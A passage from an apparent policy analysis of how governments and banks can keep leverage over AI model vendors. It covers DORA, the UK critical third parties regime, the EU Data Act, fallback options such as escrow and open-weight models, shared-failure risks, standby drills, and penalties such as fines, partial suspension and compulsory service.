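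European banks face stricter rules under DORA, which requires them to have a documented and tested exit plan for any outside technology that supports a critical function. The bank's contract must also require the provider to keep working during a transition period. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* reports that European supervisors have designated 19 providers as critical. Designation puts a provider under supervision but doesn't prove that any bank could leave it.

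Britain began using a similar regime in July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as the first four critical third parties. Regulators can require them to report incidents, submit to expert reviews and test how they would cope with disasters, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The government has not designated a company for its AI models, but Parliament's Treasury Committee thinks it may need to as banks use more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

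The British regime should make these suppliers fail less often, but it does little to make them easier for banks to leave. Banks may even rely on them more once the Bank of England oversees them. The banks remain responsible for managing the risk of relying on these suppliers.

The EU's Data Act deals more directly with leaving a provider. Since September 2025, a cloud customer has been able to end a contract on at most two months' notice, and the contract must list the data the customer can take away, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Providers may not charge for switching from January 12, 2027, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*. They may still charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, though Mondaq's *The EU Data Act* notes that the law doesn't clearly define how large this can be.

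The European Commission has proposed exempting many custom-made services under older contracts, because rewriting those contracts could be expensive. Customers probably depend most on custom-made services, so the exemption would weaken the Data Act where it is most needed. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* described the changes as still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

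A ban on switching charges would only slightly reduce the benefits department's 20 in one-off costs. A right to leave on two months' notice wouldn't help much either, because the department would need seven months to build a new system. DORA's transition period would help far more, since the old system would keep running while the new one was built.

### What each fallback protects against

A fallback that works in one kind of emergency may be useless in another. The table below covers five fallbacks, including escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the model's parameters and releases it if an agreed event occurs.

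| Fallback | After a break with the developer | With a fault in the main model | In a cloud outage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors in regular use | Works | Works unless the models share the fault | Works if they use different clouds | Constant extra cost |
| Older model from the same developer | Usually fails | Works if the fault is new | Usually fails | The developer may retire it |
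| Open-weight model on owned hardware | Works | Works unless the models share the fault | Works | Some months behind the best models |
| Escrow | Works if the agreement covers the dispute | Fails, since the copy has the same fault | Works if the customer has its own computers | The copy grows old, and a thief could steal it |
| Manual procedures | Work | Work | Work | Slow, and staff forget them |

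An older Anthropic model was a good fallback in June 2026, when the government's order covered only the company's two newest models, but it would have been no use to the Pentagon, which was excluding the whole company. Escrow would help a customer whose developer went bankrupt or refused to continue. It wouldn't help the benefits department stop the wrongful rejections, because the escrowed copy would make the same mistakes.

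When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, Lockheed Martin agreed to look to other providers. Fortune reported that Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single language-model vendor "for any portion of our work". As a defence contractor, it had strong reasons to sound calm and obedient at that moment, and it published no test of how well its other models could take over. Still, its statement is more specific than the surveys that only count vendors, because it covers every part of the company's work.

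Lockheed's preparation also made it easier for the government to carry out its threat. If large contractors had been unable to work without Claude, they would probably have pressed the Pentagon to back down, and their delays would have harmed the Pentagon's programmes. An overseer therefore benefits when the companies it oversees or buys from have fallbacks, even if it has none itself.

### Fallbacks that fail together or on first use

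A second vendor adds little protection if both vendors run their models in the same data centre. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* mentions a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected many financial firms at once. A bank with two AI models on that cloud could have lost both. Models from different companies may also need the same kind of chip, so a shortage could limit them all. Even if the computers keep working, the second model may have learned the same mistakes as the first.

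GAO had a similar worry about fighters. The F-35's engine was based on the one Pratt already made for the F-22, and the two shared many parts, so a single design fault could have affected almost all of the country's modern fighters, even though they were different aircraft. The Air Force had already grounded its whole fleet of B-1B bombers for about two months from December 1990 because of engine trouble.

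A fallback can also fail when too many customers need it at once. If a regulator suspended one of the three leading developers, its customers would all turn to the other two in the same week, and small customers might find that larger ones had already reserved the spare computing power. A department can avoid this by paying for reserved capacity or owning the computers, but both make the fallback more expensive.

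An untested standby may fail for ordinary reasons, such as an expired password or a changed file format. Suppose the department expects to switch in one month but needs four. Leaving would then cost 5 + 40 + 20 = 65, more than the 60 the department would gain, and it would find this out only after dropping its supplier.

Regular drills are the obvious remedy. The department could process all its claims with the standby for one day a month. By its figures, the quality loss would be about 0.03 if the drill succeeded and about 0.33 if the standby failed completely. The department could also send a few per cent of claims to the standby permanently, which would keep staff in practice but wouldn't show whether the standby could handle the full load.

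Drills also affect whether the developer believes the department's threat. The developer has good reason to take the threat seriously if it hears that the department worked normally for a day without the model, but if it hears that the drill was a disaster, it knows the department is bluffing. Officials may therefore be tempted to hide a bad result or avoid testing, especially during a dispute. They would do better to run the drills early, when they still have time to fix what goes wrong.

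### Penalties that work without a replacement

An overseer without a fallback can start with a fine, which for the benefits department has to be between 15 and 60. That range assumes the department notices every violation. If it notices only one in five, the developer's expected loss is at most 12, since it can leave rather than pay a fine above 60, and that is less than the 15 it saves by not fixing the fault. Larger fines wouldn't help, so the department would have to get better at finding violations. A fine also leaves the faulty system running until the developer decides to repair it.

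The legislature could instead make the penalty automatic, so that officials can't back out of imposing it. The law that forbade Pentagon officers to make large purchases without cost data seems to have worked this way on TransDigm. But officials who dislike an automatic penalty can avoid whatever triggers it. The bar on convicted auditors, for example, gave prosecutors a reason not to seek KPMG's conviction. Like any commitment made in advance, an automatic penalty can also backfire if the developer defies it.

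A milder automatic penalty would be less disruptive. For example, a developer that missed a deadline for repairing a serious fault could lose the right to take on new government work until it complied. Current users would keep their service, as Ernst & Young's existing clients did. This partial suspension would also stop dependence on the developer from growing. However, it would not help people the system is already harming, and it would barely affect a developer that already had all the customers it wanted.

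An overseer that wants to protect current users can suspend only the harmful use. A regulator might let the benefits department's model keep approving claims but require a person to review every rejection. The department would need staff for these reviews, but far fewer than it would need to process every claim by hand. This works only if the developer can separate one use or group of users from the rest, which Anthropic couldn't do in June.

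The last option is to end the contract but compel the developer to keep the service running until a replacement is ready. The Pentagon did this with Claude, and such a phase-out also made the benefits department's threat credible without a standby.

Compulsory service has limits, though. A court can order a developer to keep its service running, but it can't easily make the developer's best engineers care about a customer that is leaving. A bankrupt developer may be unable to comply, and a foreign one may refuse. Compulsory service also doesn't help when a model is so dangerous that the overseer wants it shut off immediately. The overseer then has to have a fallback ready or accept the disruption.
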